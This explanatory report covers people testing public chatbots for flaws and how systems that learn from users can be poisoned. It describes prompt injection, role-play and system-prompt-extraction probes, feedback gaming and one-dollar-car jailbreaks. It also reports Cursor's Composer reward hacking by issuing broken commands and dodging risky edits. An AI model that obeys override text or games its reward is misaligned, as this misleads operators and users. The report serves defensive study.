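# Users who test public AI systems for flaws, and the risks when those systems learn from their users

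## How public AI systems are probed, and how some learn from use

Governments and companies run chatbots that answer the public's questions about taxes, benefits, orders and accounts. Most of these chatbots use a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some users probe them by typing inputs chosen to make them fail or show their limits, whether out of curiosity, to warn the public or to cause harm. Probing can reveal flaws in a system whose model stays fixed while it is in use. When a system learns from its users, probing can also change the answers that other people get, as Microsoft found in 2016 when users taught its chatbot Tay to post abuse.

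Marty, the assistant on the website of Van Buren County, Michigan, answers questions about property tax, permits and court dates. In an undated post, *Marty AI*, county staff describe how two people, or perhaps one person twice, tested it within a week. One user asked how to avoid paying property tax, then whether removing the roof would help, then what else to hide before the assessor came. Marty answered each time that fraud is illegal and pointed to hardship programmes, payment plans and appeals. When the user claimed that Marty had just helped with a fraud, Marty denied it. The other user told Marty to ignore its rules, reveal its training data and write Python code, and it wrote a little code. Within hours, according to the post, staff had ruled out programming advice and conversations in which a user asks Marty to imagine being a different bot. The post says they also banned the phrase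 "prompt injection", though much of the post is in jest.

Van Buren County concluded that digital tools "learn fast, if we let them", but in its account the staff did the learning. They read a log, decided that it showed deliberate tests, and changed the safeguards. Elsewhere the county calls Marty "trained on county-specific information", which sounds like a change to the model itself. The notes of a staff meeting, *Digital Innovation Task Force Meeting* (2026), suggest that staff instead upload files and corrections to a knowledge base. It runs on an outside vendor's platform that costs $120 a month, and the vendor's software splits and indexes the files in a way the county cannot inspect.

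Notes from another meeting, Van Buren County's *Digital Innovation Task Force Meeting (9/25/25)* (2025), put Marty's traffic at about 10,000 conversations a year, or roughly 200 a week, few enough for someone to read the unusual ones. The notes also mention a recent failed attempt to "jailbreak" Marty, which may or may not be one of the two tests in the post. They are weak evidence on such details because AI software writes the summaries from audio recordings, with light editing, according to Van Buren County's *Digital Innovation Task Force* page. The county reported no test of the tightened version. A ban on the words "prompt injection" would catch only people who name the technique, which they don't need to do to use it.

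### The parts of a deployed chatbot

GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using guidance from the British government's website, is publicly described in much more detail than Marty. Its operator listed the components in an official record, Government Digital Service's *DSIT* (October 2025), and its engineers explained the design in Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

At the centre is a model that the operator did not build. In October 2025 it was Claude Sonnet 4, from the company Anthropic. The Government Digital Service does not train it, so conversations leave its parameters (the numbers that training sets, and that determine how the model responds) exactly as they were. Such a model is frozen. Around it the operator has put instructions, a document search, filters and logs, and a question passes through them in roughly this order:

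1. A pattern check looks for email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one.
2. The model sorts the question into a category, such as a greeting, a request for advice or something the guidance can answer, and picks a response strategy from a fixed set. A separate filter blocks inappropriate questions.
3. A search finds relevant passages. The operator has cut about 100,000 web pages into some 700,000 pieces, and a second model turns each piece, and the question, into a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
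4. The model receives the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the passages and the question, and writes an answer. The instructions tell it to rely on the government's guidance alone.
5. Another filter, itself a language model, checks the answer for tone, quality and unwanted advice before the user gets it.

The system stores questions, answers and the model's intermediate responses for 12 months, and a staff tool highlights malicious use.

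Who can fix a flaw depends on where it is. Staff can rewrite a loosely worded instruction in an afternoon, as Van Buren County did, and can correct or remove a misleading page. If the flaw comes from the model's training, the operator can add a filter, switch to another model or wait for the supplier to fix it.

### Kinds of probe

Between them, Marty's two testers tried most of the standard tests. Asking a county assistant for Python code is an out-of-scope request. It is harmless in itself, but it shows whether the operator has confined the model to its job. A general-purpose model can write code, give recipes and compose poems unless something stops it. GOV.UK Chat's sorting step exists partly to catch such requests.

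In role play, the user asks the model to answer as somebody else, typically a character or a different bot that the rules do not apply to. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, describe conversations that begin as harmless fiction and move, turn by turn, towards a request that the model would have refused at the start. A filter that examines one message at a time may find nothing wrong with any individual message. Zhang and colleagues add that many systems condense the earlier part of a long conversation to save space, and that an instruction planted early can survive this process.

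In a false-premise test, the user states something untrue to see whether the model goes along with it. The claim that Marty had "just helped" with a fraud was easy to check, because the model could compare it with the earlier messages. The model has much less to check against when a claim is about the world outside the conversation, such as that the user works for the assessor or that a rule changed last week.

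Prompt injection works because the model receives the operator's instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's words as one run of text. It has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions it should follow, so it can end up following text that it should treat only as content. Zhang and colleagues include the direct form, in which the user types the overriding instruction, as Marty's second tester did. They also describe an indirect form, in which the instruction is hidden in material that the system fetches. Their example is a product-review page with concealed text telling an assistant that the user has approved a payment. GOV.UK Chat is less open to this than an assistant that reads the whole web, because its index holds only government pages and it takes no actions on a user's behalf.

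Other probes try to extract the system prompt, the filter rules, or the training data. This information can help with further attacks, because a tester who knows the exact wording of a rule can look for cases it doesn't cover.

"Jailbreak" can apply to any of these, because it describes a result, which is that the user has got the model to produce what its makers trained or instructed it to refuse. Operators define the term differently. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) defines it as manipulating a model into producing inappropriate or harmful content, while the 2025 record covers any output outside the tool's intended use. Marty's scrap of Python would count under the wider definition but probably not under the narrower one. The choice of definition therefore affects the totals that operators publish. During two pilots, GOV.UK Chat received 508 jailbreak attempts and its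 filters stopped every one, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). Such a count can only include attempts that a person or a filter recognised. Government Digital Service had produced jailbreaks in its own testing before the 2024 pilot, and its outside assessors warned that nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

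### How use changes a system

None of those 508 attempts altered the model, though they might have in other systems. Operators and developers can use what users do to change a system's later behavior in at least five ways, which the table lists roughly from slow to fast. The order is loose because Van Buren County's staff changed Marty in hours, far faster than most companies retrain a model.

| Route | What changes | Whom a change reaches | Does a person approve it? |
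|---|---|---|---|
| Staff edits | Instructions, filters, documents | Everyone | Yes, each change |
| Periodic preference tuning | The model's parameters | Everyone, from the next release | The release as a whole, not each rating |
| Frequent reinforcement learning from live use | The model's parameters | Everyone, within hours | Not necessarily; automatic tests may decide |
| Stored memory | Notes that the system reads again later | One user, or everyone who shares the store | Usually not |
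| Test-time learning | Some parameters, during the conversation | One session, or more if the system keeps the update | No; it takes effect at once |

Marty changed because staff edited it. GOV.UK Chat's team also works from its logs, but under a stricter rule. The Government Digital Service says it cannot make one-off fixes for particular questions because the tool covers hundreds of thousands of pages, and it tests each change against measures such as accuracy, completeness and whether the answer sticks to its sources. Its staff have also written test questions with ideal answers, which they use to evaluate the system and never to train a model. A hostile user can waste the time of either system's staff or provoke them into making a clumsy rule, but to do more, the user would have to persuade one of them.

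Preference tuning changes the model itself. People compare or rate answers, training turns those judgements into a reward signal (a number scoring how good an output was), and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well. The raters may be paid workers or ordinary users pressing thumbs up or down. User ratings were used in part for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The person at the company who decides to release the new version can't read millions of ratings first, so they judge the ratings' combined effect through tests. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) puts the usual interval between releases at a few months.

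Their own company, Cursor, which makes a code editor, has shortened that interval to hours. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and may display it as a suggestion, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Nobody has to rate anything, because accepting or ignoring a suggestion is the rating. Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, then showing a suggestion earns on average

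0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will make a suggestion when it has better than a one-in-four chance and otherwise show nothing.

Cursor trains its model with reinforcement learning, in which the model varies its behaviour and each update makes the choices that earned more reward more likely. In Cursor's version, the update calculation is valid only for choices made by the current model, so after every update Cursor has to give users the new model to collect fresh data. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted the new model's suggestions 28% more often.

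Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe cycles of about five hours, each drawing on billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). They say each new version must pass a set of automatic tests before release, and they mention no person who approves it. The gains they report for Composer 1.5 are small but enough to explain the approach's appeal: users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

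Jackson and colleagues also report two problems that arose without any attacker. At first Cursor threw away examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could earn no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write, and the rate of edits began to fall. Staff found both problems and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with live users than in a simulation, because people who want their work done will complain. That argument is reasonable, but it assumes that users' reactions reflect what they want from the tool.

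A system with stored memory keeps information from past conversations and adds it to the prompt of later ones, without changing the model's parameters. GOV.UK Chat has a mild form of this. It uses a person's earlier messages to interpret new questions until the person clears them, according to *About GOV.UK Chat*, and the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* states that a conversation can continue over several sessions. A user who fills that history with nonsense spoils only their own answers. The risk is greater when people share a memory store. Zhang and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a medical assistant whose long-term memory takes in a falsified record. A clinician later asks about a dose, and the assistant reasons soundly from the false record to a dangerous answer. Testing the model without its memory would not reveal the problem.

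Test-time learning goes furthest, because the system updates some of the model's parameters on the inputs it receives while it is answering. Researchers have tried this in experimental models. If the system discards the update when the session ends, only that user is exposed to its effects. If it carries the update into other sessions, one person's text affects how the model responds to other users, and there is no release step at which someone could stop the change.

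### Exploring a system and altering its training

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) drew this distinction for spam filters and intrusion detectors, programs that learn to flag suspicious network traffic. The paper calls an attack exploratory if it leaves training untouched and only discovers something about the system, for instance by probing it, and causative if it alters training by influencing the training data. Causative attacks are now more commonly called poisoning.

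Barreno and colleagues pointed out that even a refusal such as "Request denied" helps an attacker, who can map what the system accepts one attempt at a time. An attacker who knows nothing about how the system separates accepted from refused inputs may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, but one who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few. They advised designers to assume that attackers know the algorithm.

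They also sorted attacks by the kind of damage they do. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. Both kinds apply to chatbots. Marty's first tester was exploring for an integrity failure, in this case advice on fraud. A causative attack on availability would train an assistant to refuse ordinary questions until residents gave up on it or the operator switched it off.

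Barreno and colleagues argued that a system that trains continuously is more open to causative attacks, because its behaviour is already changing and an attacker can shape the change. If the attacker moves slowly, the operator may not notice. The researchers saw an unavoidable trade-off, in which a system that takes more from new data adapts better but is more exposed to whoever supplies the data.

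Whether a test only explores a system or also alters it depends on the system as well as the attack. Suppose a user sends an assistant a borderline request, gets a refusal and presses thumbs down. If the model is frozen, the user learns where the boundary lies and the rating is logged, but the model doesn't change. If the model trains on ratings, the same message and click also make it slightly less likely to refuse. This can happen without the tester intending it or knowing about it, because the update depends only on the data. Zhang and colleagues describe a deliberate version, which they call feedback gaming. Automated accounts send requests that each look harmless, reward permissive answers and punish refusals, until the system has shifted far enough to comply with a dangerous request.

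Under Cursor's simplified reward, a minority of testers could stop the model from showing useful suggestions. Suppose that programmers would accept 30% of the suggestions in some situation, so the model should show them. If testers who reject everything send more than one sixth of the requests in that situation, the observed acceptance rate falls below 25%, and the model learns to show nothing there to anyone. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and with 400 million requests a day, a handful of testers would make up a negligible share of the requests in any common situation, though they might send most of them in a rare one.

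Probing can also improve a system that learns from its users. Composer learned a bad habit when Cursor discarded its invalid commands, and learned the opposite once Cursor counted them as failures. The effect of a successful jailbreak in a training log also depends on how it is scored. Training on it makes the system more likely to refuse next time if a reviewer marks the answer as a failure, but makes the next jailbreak easier if the tester's thumbs up is used directly as the reward.

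## Reported cases of users testing government and company chatbots

Van Buren County published the story itself, but most accounts of people testing a chatbot come from journalists, auditors or the testers. In the cases below, staff made all the changes that operators described, and no operator mentioned retraining a model on what testers had typed.

Some of these chatbots gave wrong answers to ordinary questions that any user might have asked. Others misbehaved only when a user tried hard to make them. An operator needs better documents, better search and routine accuracy checks to correct wrong answers. Resisting determined testers requires filters, limits on what the bot will discuss, and someone watching the logs. Fixing one problem may not help with the other, and can make it worse.

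### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in the autumn of 2023. It ran on Microsoft's cloud service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024 reporters asked it questions a shopkeeper or landlord might ask, and they got wrong answers without having to trick it. The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) described answers saying that bosses could take workers' tips and that landlords could turn tenants away because of the source of their income. Another answer said that a business could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

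Readers then tested the bot with their own questions. A tenant attorney asked whether New Yorkers may withhold rent when a landlord doesn't make repairs, and posted a screenshot of the bot's answer, an unqualified no. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that when reporters asked the same question twice, in the same words, both answers were very different from the one in the screenshot. One included a statement the reporters hadn't seen before, that the bot was an AI language model and not a lawyer. They suspected that the city was changing the bot while they tested it.

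Mayor Eric Adams said he had given the story to his team and told them to fix the problems, but he kept the bot online. The city also put a more prominent warning on the page, telling users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When the reporters asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. A warning on the page doesn't affect a chatbot's answers unless someone also adds it to the model's instructions. The city's technology office told Engadget (2024) that the tool had already given thousands of people timely and accurate answers.

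Twenty-one months later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the faults remained. When auditors asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the bot replied that it had information only on New York City government topics. They asked again and got a detailed answer. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" produced nothing useful, while "5 year old kid" worked, and even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors noted that this could particularly disadvantage people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

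The city's own staff had reviewed 48 questions that the bot should have answered and found 23 on government services that it had not, including one about who the mayor was. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city had improved some answers after the 2024 reports but also appeared to narrow the range of questions the bot would take. This restriction may explain some of the later refusals, though the auditors did not trace their cause. If so, it protected the city from embarrassing answers but also kept people from getting answers about trash collection and cash assistance.

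The city and the auditors also disagreed about how often the bot was right. The city claimed accuracy above 95%. The auditors replied that the city had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded, and that dividing by the number of questions people asked would give between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The city reported about 2.25% negative user feedback, while the auditors reported 71%. Both figures could come from the same ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and gave 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The 50 thumbs-down ratings were 71% of all ratings and about 2.3% of 2,200 questions.

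The auditors objected that the city was counting everyone who left no rating as satisfied. Their own percentage may overstate dissatisfaction, because annoyed people are probably more likely to click. Only about 3% of questions were rated, so the ratings cannot show how satisfied users were overall. A model tuned on them would have learned what a good answer is from 70 people, most of whom were unhappy.

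The auditors recommended red teaming, which means organised attacks on a system to find its flaws. The city said it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test, but the summary had too little detail for the auditors to tell whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable", said it cost around half a million dollars and proposed cutting it to save money. His spokesperson said a member of his transition team had seen the reporters' stories. By 4 February the city had taken the bot down.

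### A customer who was not testing anything

At a public panel in March 2024, shortly before the first Markup report, New York's commissioner for small business brought up an Air Canada chatbot that had given a customer wrong information about refunds, and he said that this "can't happen to government."

The customer, Jake Moffatt, was booking a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's bereavement travel page, which the chatbot's answer linked to, ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied on time but got no refund. An Air Canada representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

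In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site, since customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more trustworthy than another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

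The reasoning is a problem for any operator that relies on telling users to double-check, but its reach is limited. Business Law Today points out that the decision did not come from a court, and Rivers did not have to weigh an explicit warning like the one New York had posted. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case may not involve a language model.

Moffatt's claim rested on negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the customer reasonably relied on a careless false statement and lost money as a result. Moffatt could show both. Someone who has spent an hour coaxing a chatbot into an absurd promise would find it much harder to show that they reasonably relied on it.

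### The one-dollar car and the swearing parcel bot

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville when he noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. To see how general the chatbot was, he asked it for a Python script, the same out-of-scope request that one of Marty's testers made. It wrote one, and he posted the screenshots. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) describes what happened after the screenshots spread.

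Other users tried to make the bot act against the dealer's interests. According to The Decoder, Colin Fraser posed as a manager at the dealership and told the bot what to offer. He got it to lower the price of a Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and include extras such as a luxury weekend at a resort. Chris Bakke got the bot to confirm the sale of a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Business Insider noted that the agreement was not legally binding.

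The bot's supplier, Fullpath, served several hundred dealers by its chief executive's estimate. It learned of the trouble from an automatic alert about unusual traffic and then from a tweet. Its staff shut the bot down on that dealer's site and released an update to identify and ban such users. Fullpath said in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot* that it had "thwarted every attempt" out of more than 3,000 over the weekend and never shared dealership data. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, was more modest, telling Business Insider that failed attempts far outnumbered the few that went viral and that anyone who wants a chatbot to do silly tricks can get it to. His version fits the screenshots. Fullpath's claim to have thwarted every attempt is true only if it counts just the attempts to get confidential data or unrestricted use of the underlying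 model.

A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to find a parcel through the chatbot of the delivery firm DPD. The chatbot could not help him or connect him with a person. He then asked it for a joke and a poem about how bad it was, and it supplied both (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless’*). It told him that it was not allowed to swear, but swore when he asked again. According to The Independent's *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*, he had told it to disregard any rules and to be over the top in its hatred of DPD.

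DPD said it had used AI in its chat successfully for years and that an error had followed a system update the day before. It disabled the AI at once and began to update it, and by the following Monday the chatbot seemed to be back. The explanation is plausible, since an update can remove or weaken an instruction that used to work. It covers the swearing, which appeared only because Beauchamp asked for it. DPD's statement did not mention that the chatbot could neither trace a parcel nor pass the customer to someone who could, a fault that any customer might have met. Beauchamp later told a broadcaster he knew only that the parcel had gone back, TechInformed reported.

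### GOV.UK Chat before and after its pilots

The British government said openly that it expected hostile users of its chatbot. Before the November 2024 pilot, the Government Digital Service wrote that jailbreaks remained possible and that its team would monitor real use and adapt the safeguards. It said a typical user was highly unlikely to see harmful output, because only people trying to force such answers would get them.

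Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results of two pilots. In the first, on the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In the second, inside a test version of the GOV.UK app, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. If each of the 508 recorded jailbreak attempts was a single question, they made up about 1.9% of the total. A public body that opens a chatbot to thousands of people should therefore expect to receive hostile inputs routinely.

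According to the operator, none of them worked, but the bot had more trouble with ordinary questions. The share of answers that assessors rated accurate rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. To be rated accurate, an answer must meet every requirement for published government content, and many of those that fail are incomplete. The team also found that some people got no answer because the bot couldn't confidently answer their questions as phrased. It taught the bot to ask a clarifying question in such cases, and the bot now answers 88% of questions within its scope.

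The safeguards also slow the chatbot for users who never attack it. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and satisfaction rose when the researchers simulated faster ones. Showing each answer as the model writes it could shorten the wait, but the team would have to redesign some of the safeguards, because a filter currently checks each answer before the user sees it.

The service made the chatbot available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, and it performed as well as in the recent pilot, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, took part in safety checks before the release. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reported that the app had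 563,000 registered users that month, who could choose to turn the chatbot on. In August, Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described it as an experimental tool.

### A government site that sends its users to Grok

The American site realfood.gov has none of these systems around its model, as far as its operators have disclosed. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., promoted the site in early 2026 as a guide to the government's new dietary guidelines, and a Super Bowl advertisement sent viewers there. The site has a text box that invites visitors to ask an AI about food. Whatever they type, the box sends them to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

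Journalists tested the Grok-powered chatbot on RFK Jr.'s food website in two different ways. *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum*, from 404 Media, reports that Grok answered the question in the title and another about the most nutritious part of the human body to eat. For *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees*, Mullin (2026) asked about protein, as someone reading the dietary guidelines might, and received advice that contradicted some of them. A dietitian called Grok's advice inconsistent or misleading, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Nutrition's Lindsay Malone discusses misleading nutrition information given by AI tool* (2026).

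The protein questions matter more for public information than the absurd ones, because the site exists to explain the guidelines. An answer that conflicts with the guidelines may still be sound nutrition advice, but it can give visitors to a government page advice that the government has not given. An operator could reduce that risk by having the model answer only from the guidelines, as GOV.UK Chat does with published guidance. A topic filter would probably catch the questions about cannibalism.

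A White House official told reporters that the chatbot was the publicly available version of Grok and an approved government tool, and that people were welcome to use any AI model they chose. Government Executive (2026) reported that the White House and the two departments involved did not answer questions about what guardrails were in place, and that xAI did not respond to a request for comment. When the government only links to another company's public product, it can remove the link or put its own system between users and the product, but it has no instructions or filters of its own to tighten.

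Grok had already done badly in a more systematic test. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, set up test accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and tried Grok in its app, on its website and through its account on X. The reviewers tested image and video generation, the companion characters and several modes, including one meant for children. They rated the overall risk "unacceptable", citing serious safety failures, weak age checks and failing content moderation. We can learn little about dietary advice from this rating. But test accounts show how a whole product treats a particular kind of user, so parents can learn more from them than from one startling screenshot.

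### Screenshots and logs

The New York case is the best argument for letting outsiders test public chatbots. At the panel in March 2024, the small-business commissioner still said the bot had earned people's trust. Within weeks, the reporters showed that it misstated basic law, and their work contributed to its removal two years later. Operators can also benefit from outside testing. After users spent a weekend trying to misuse its bot, Fullpath had a record of thousands of ways people might abuse it. The Government Digital Service invited the public to help it find weaknesses by testing in the open.

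The case against publicizing these tests is partly that screenshots leave out context. Horwitz said that most people asked Fullpath's bot about brake lights and service appointments, and that the testers did not behave like normal shoppers. Headlines can also leave out the user's part. Someone who read only the headline of the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* could easily think the chatbot had sworn unprovoked at a man asking about his parcel. Publicity can also harm other users. The dealer's real customers lost their chatbot because of what strangers had done with it.

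An operator that keeps logs can find the conversation behind a screenshot, read the earlier turns, see whether the user asked for the offending words, and count how many similar attempts failed. Outsiders seldom get to do this, but Business Insider reviewed some of Fullpath's logs and confirmed that the bot had often rejected silly requests and insisted on talking about cars. This supports Horwitz's general account, though "often" is a much weaker claim than Fullpath's "every".

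A journalist without access to a chatbot's logs can check a screenshot only by asking the chatbot the same question. The Autopian tried this about a day after the Chevrolet screenshots appeared, found that the bot refused questions unrelated to cars, and told readers it could not prove the screenshots were genuine. Failing to get the same answer does not prove a screenshot is fake, because the operator may have fixed the fault in the meantime. A language model also usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers a minute apart.

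Reviews of chatbot logs can also miss failures. New York's weekly report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses, while the Comptroller's auditors found some by asking a question twice. Staff who judge each logged answer separately can easily miss that two users received opposite advice. They may also fail to recognise a wrong answer, such as one about tips, when it is confident and polite.

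### How often chatbots fail

Case reports cannot give a rate of failure, because nobody knows how many tests were run. Reporters rarely have a story when a chatbot gives sound answers, so published cases make chatbots look worse than they are. The dollar-car trick was famous enough that some failed attempts were published. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes trying it without success on Ford dealers' bots, and The Autopian asked another Chevrolet dealer's bot for a one-dollar Blazer and was refused. Published cases also leave out wrong answers that nobody noticed, which has the opposite effect on how reliable chatbots appear.

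Operators have the totals, but their figures show less than they seem to. Some weeks after releasing its My AI chatbot in 2023, Snapchat said that only 0.01% of the bot's responses contained undesired content, most often because it repeated a user's own inappropriate words, according to Axios' *The public loves trying to push chatbots over the edge*. Because that figure averages over all users, parents can't infer from it what an ordinary child will see, and security teams can't infer how well the bot withstands attack.

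GOV.UK Chat's record of no successes in 508 attempts is more informative because it counts only attacks. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a true success rate of 0.6% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty (0.994^508 ≈ 0.05), so the pilots' results don't rule out a rate slightly below 0.6%. These assumptions are simplifications, because real attempts vary in skill and testers can learn from refusals.

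Attacks that rarely work for a single user can still succeed when many people try. If one hostile message in 500 succeeded, a person who sent only one would almost certainly fail. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%, and after 3,000, roughly the number Fullpath counted in a weekend, it would be above 99%. Someone would then almost certainly have a screenshot that could go viral, even though the bot had refused nearly everyone who tried.

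## What interviews, chat logs and public contests show about the testers

Chris White and Ashley Beauchamp became known because their screenshots spread, so they may not be typical of the people who test chatbots. To find out who else does it and how often they succeed, researchers have interviewed testers, collected their conversations and invited them to compete for prizes.

### Why people attack language models

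*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who deliberately got language models to misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers first approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked them to suggest others. The interviewees included academics, software engineers, a penetration tester, an artist, students and someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers also asked them to share their screens and demonstrate an attack, because concrete examples made the conversations more productive.

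Most of the interviewees tested models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Some played games with a set goal, such as getting a model to recommend cannibalism or describe ways to evade tax. The person who asked Marty how to hide things from the assessor may have been playing a similar game. Many interviewees also worried about what the technology might do. One wanted the public to see how quickly the safeguards fail against a clever opponent, so that nobody would assume the head of OpenAI had the technology under control. Others tested models for a living, hoped to be hired to do it, or liked the attention. One interviewee's joke, written with ChatGPT, reached about 100,000 people.

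None of the 28 interviewees said they wanted to do harm, but this is weak evidence about how common malice is. Inie and colleagues concede that people were unlikely to tell them about anything illegal. They also recruited from people who share their jailbreaks openly, and they define red teaming as non-malicious. A fraudster who had found a way to get account details out of a bank's chatbot would have no reason to post it online, and so would not have been in the sample. The researchers wanted to map the range of motives and mostly avoided counting how many people held each view, so we can learn from their study why some people test models, but not what share of testers have each motive.

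Most non-professional interviewees spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and an attack that worked one day often failed the next because companies kept updating their models. People posted their successes on Twitter, Reddit and Discord, where others altered them and tried again. Even professional red teamers built their collections of attacks from what they found on Twitter. One interviewee thought that perhaps a dozen people there were inventing attacks. If that was roughly right, most of the hostile messages an operator receives may come from people who copied someone else's attack.

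Another interviewee distinguished harm to the tester from harm to others. If a private chatbot is rude and "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?" This person saw a problem when people can trick a bot on social media into insulting somebody else. The distinction holds for a frozen model, but not for one that trains on its conversations, because a private exchange can then affect what the model says to other people.

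Testing has become more of a profession since 2022, and people bring the habits of their training to it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, found that practitioners trained in reinforcement learning treated the work as a search through many possible inputs, while those with a background in language processing saw it in terms of familiar classification tasks. A company that hires testers from only one of these backgrounds may get a narrow set of tests.

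### Audits by users

Many people who find a fault in a system were not looking for one. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title term for cases in which users notice harmful behaviour during ordinary use and start to investigate it. They collected 15 cases, from search engines to credit cards, and examined four closely using discussion threads and news reports. None of the four involves a chatbot, but the investigations resemble readers' tests of New York City's bot.

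The best-known case began in September 2020, when a man posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter to illustrate a problem with the video software Zoom. Twitter's software cropped the preview so that only he was visible. He flipped the picture and got the same result. Other users then tried their own pictures. One long image had the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and the preview always showed McConnell. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, so users swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and some tried pictures of dogs.

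Twitter had said that it tested the model for bias before using it. After the users' audit, it said it would rely less on the model and give people more control over how their pictures appeared. Shen and colleagues describe four phases in such audits: someone notices a problem, that person tells others, people form and test hypotheses about it, and the company may fix something. Many audits stop before the last phase.

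Shen and colleagues suggest that audits are most powerful when users with different experiences can discuss them. The Twitter case fits this view, as does a January 2019 complaint from a user who noticed that the same algorithm had cut the heads of two women out of a preview but kept those of two men. Few people joined in, and little came of the complaint, although the two people who started the audits had similar numbers of followers.

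The other two cases show that the attention a complaint gets is separate from its accuracy. Business owners on the review site Yelp suspected from about 2011 that it hid good reviews of businesses that had refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums, and the dispute led to almost 700 lawsuits, all unsuccessful. Guests on Booking.com noticed that giving a hotel the lowest mark for everything produced a score of 2.5 out of 10. The site gave them no way to talk to each other, and their complaints got little publicity. But their claim was true, and anyone could check it by entering a few ratings. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1. Shen and colleagues began with well-known cases and searched the news for more, so we can't use their collection to estimate how often users' suspicions are wrong, or how often nobody notices a correct one.

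Users have an advantage over a company's own testers because they bring situations the company did not think of. Shen and colleagues mention a team that spent months looking for racial and gender bias in image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Outsiders in a contest would have missed this too if the organisers had asked them to look only for racial and gender bias.

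### Collected conversations and shares of traffic

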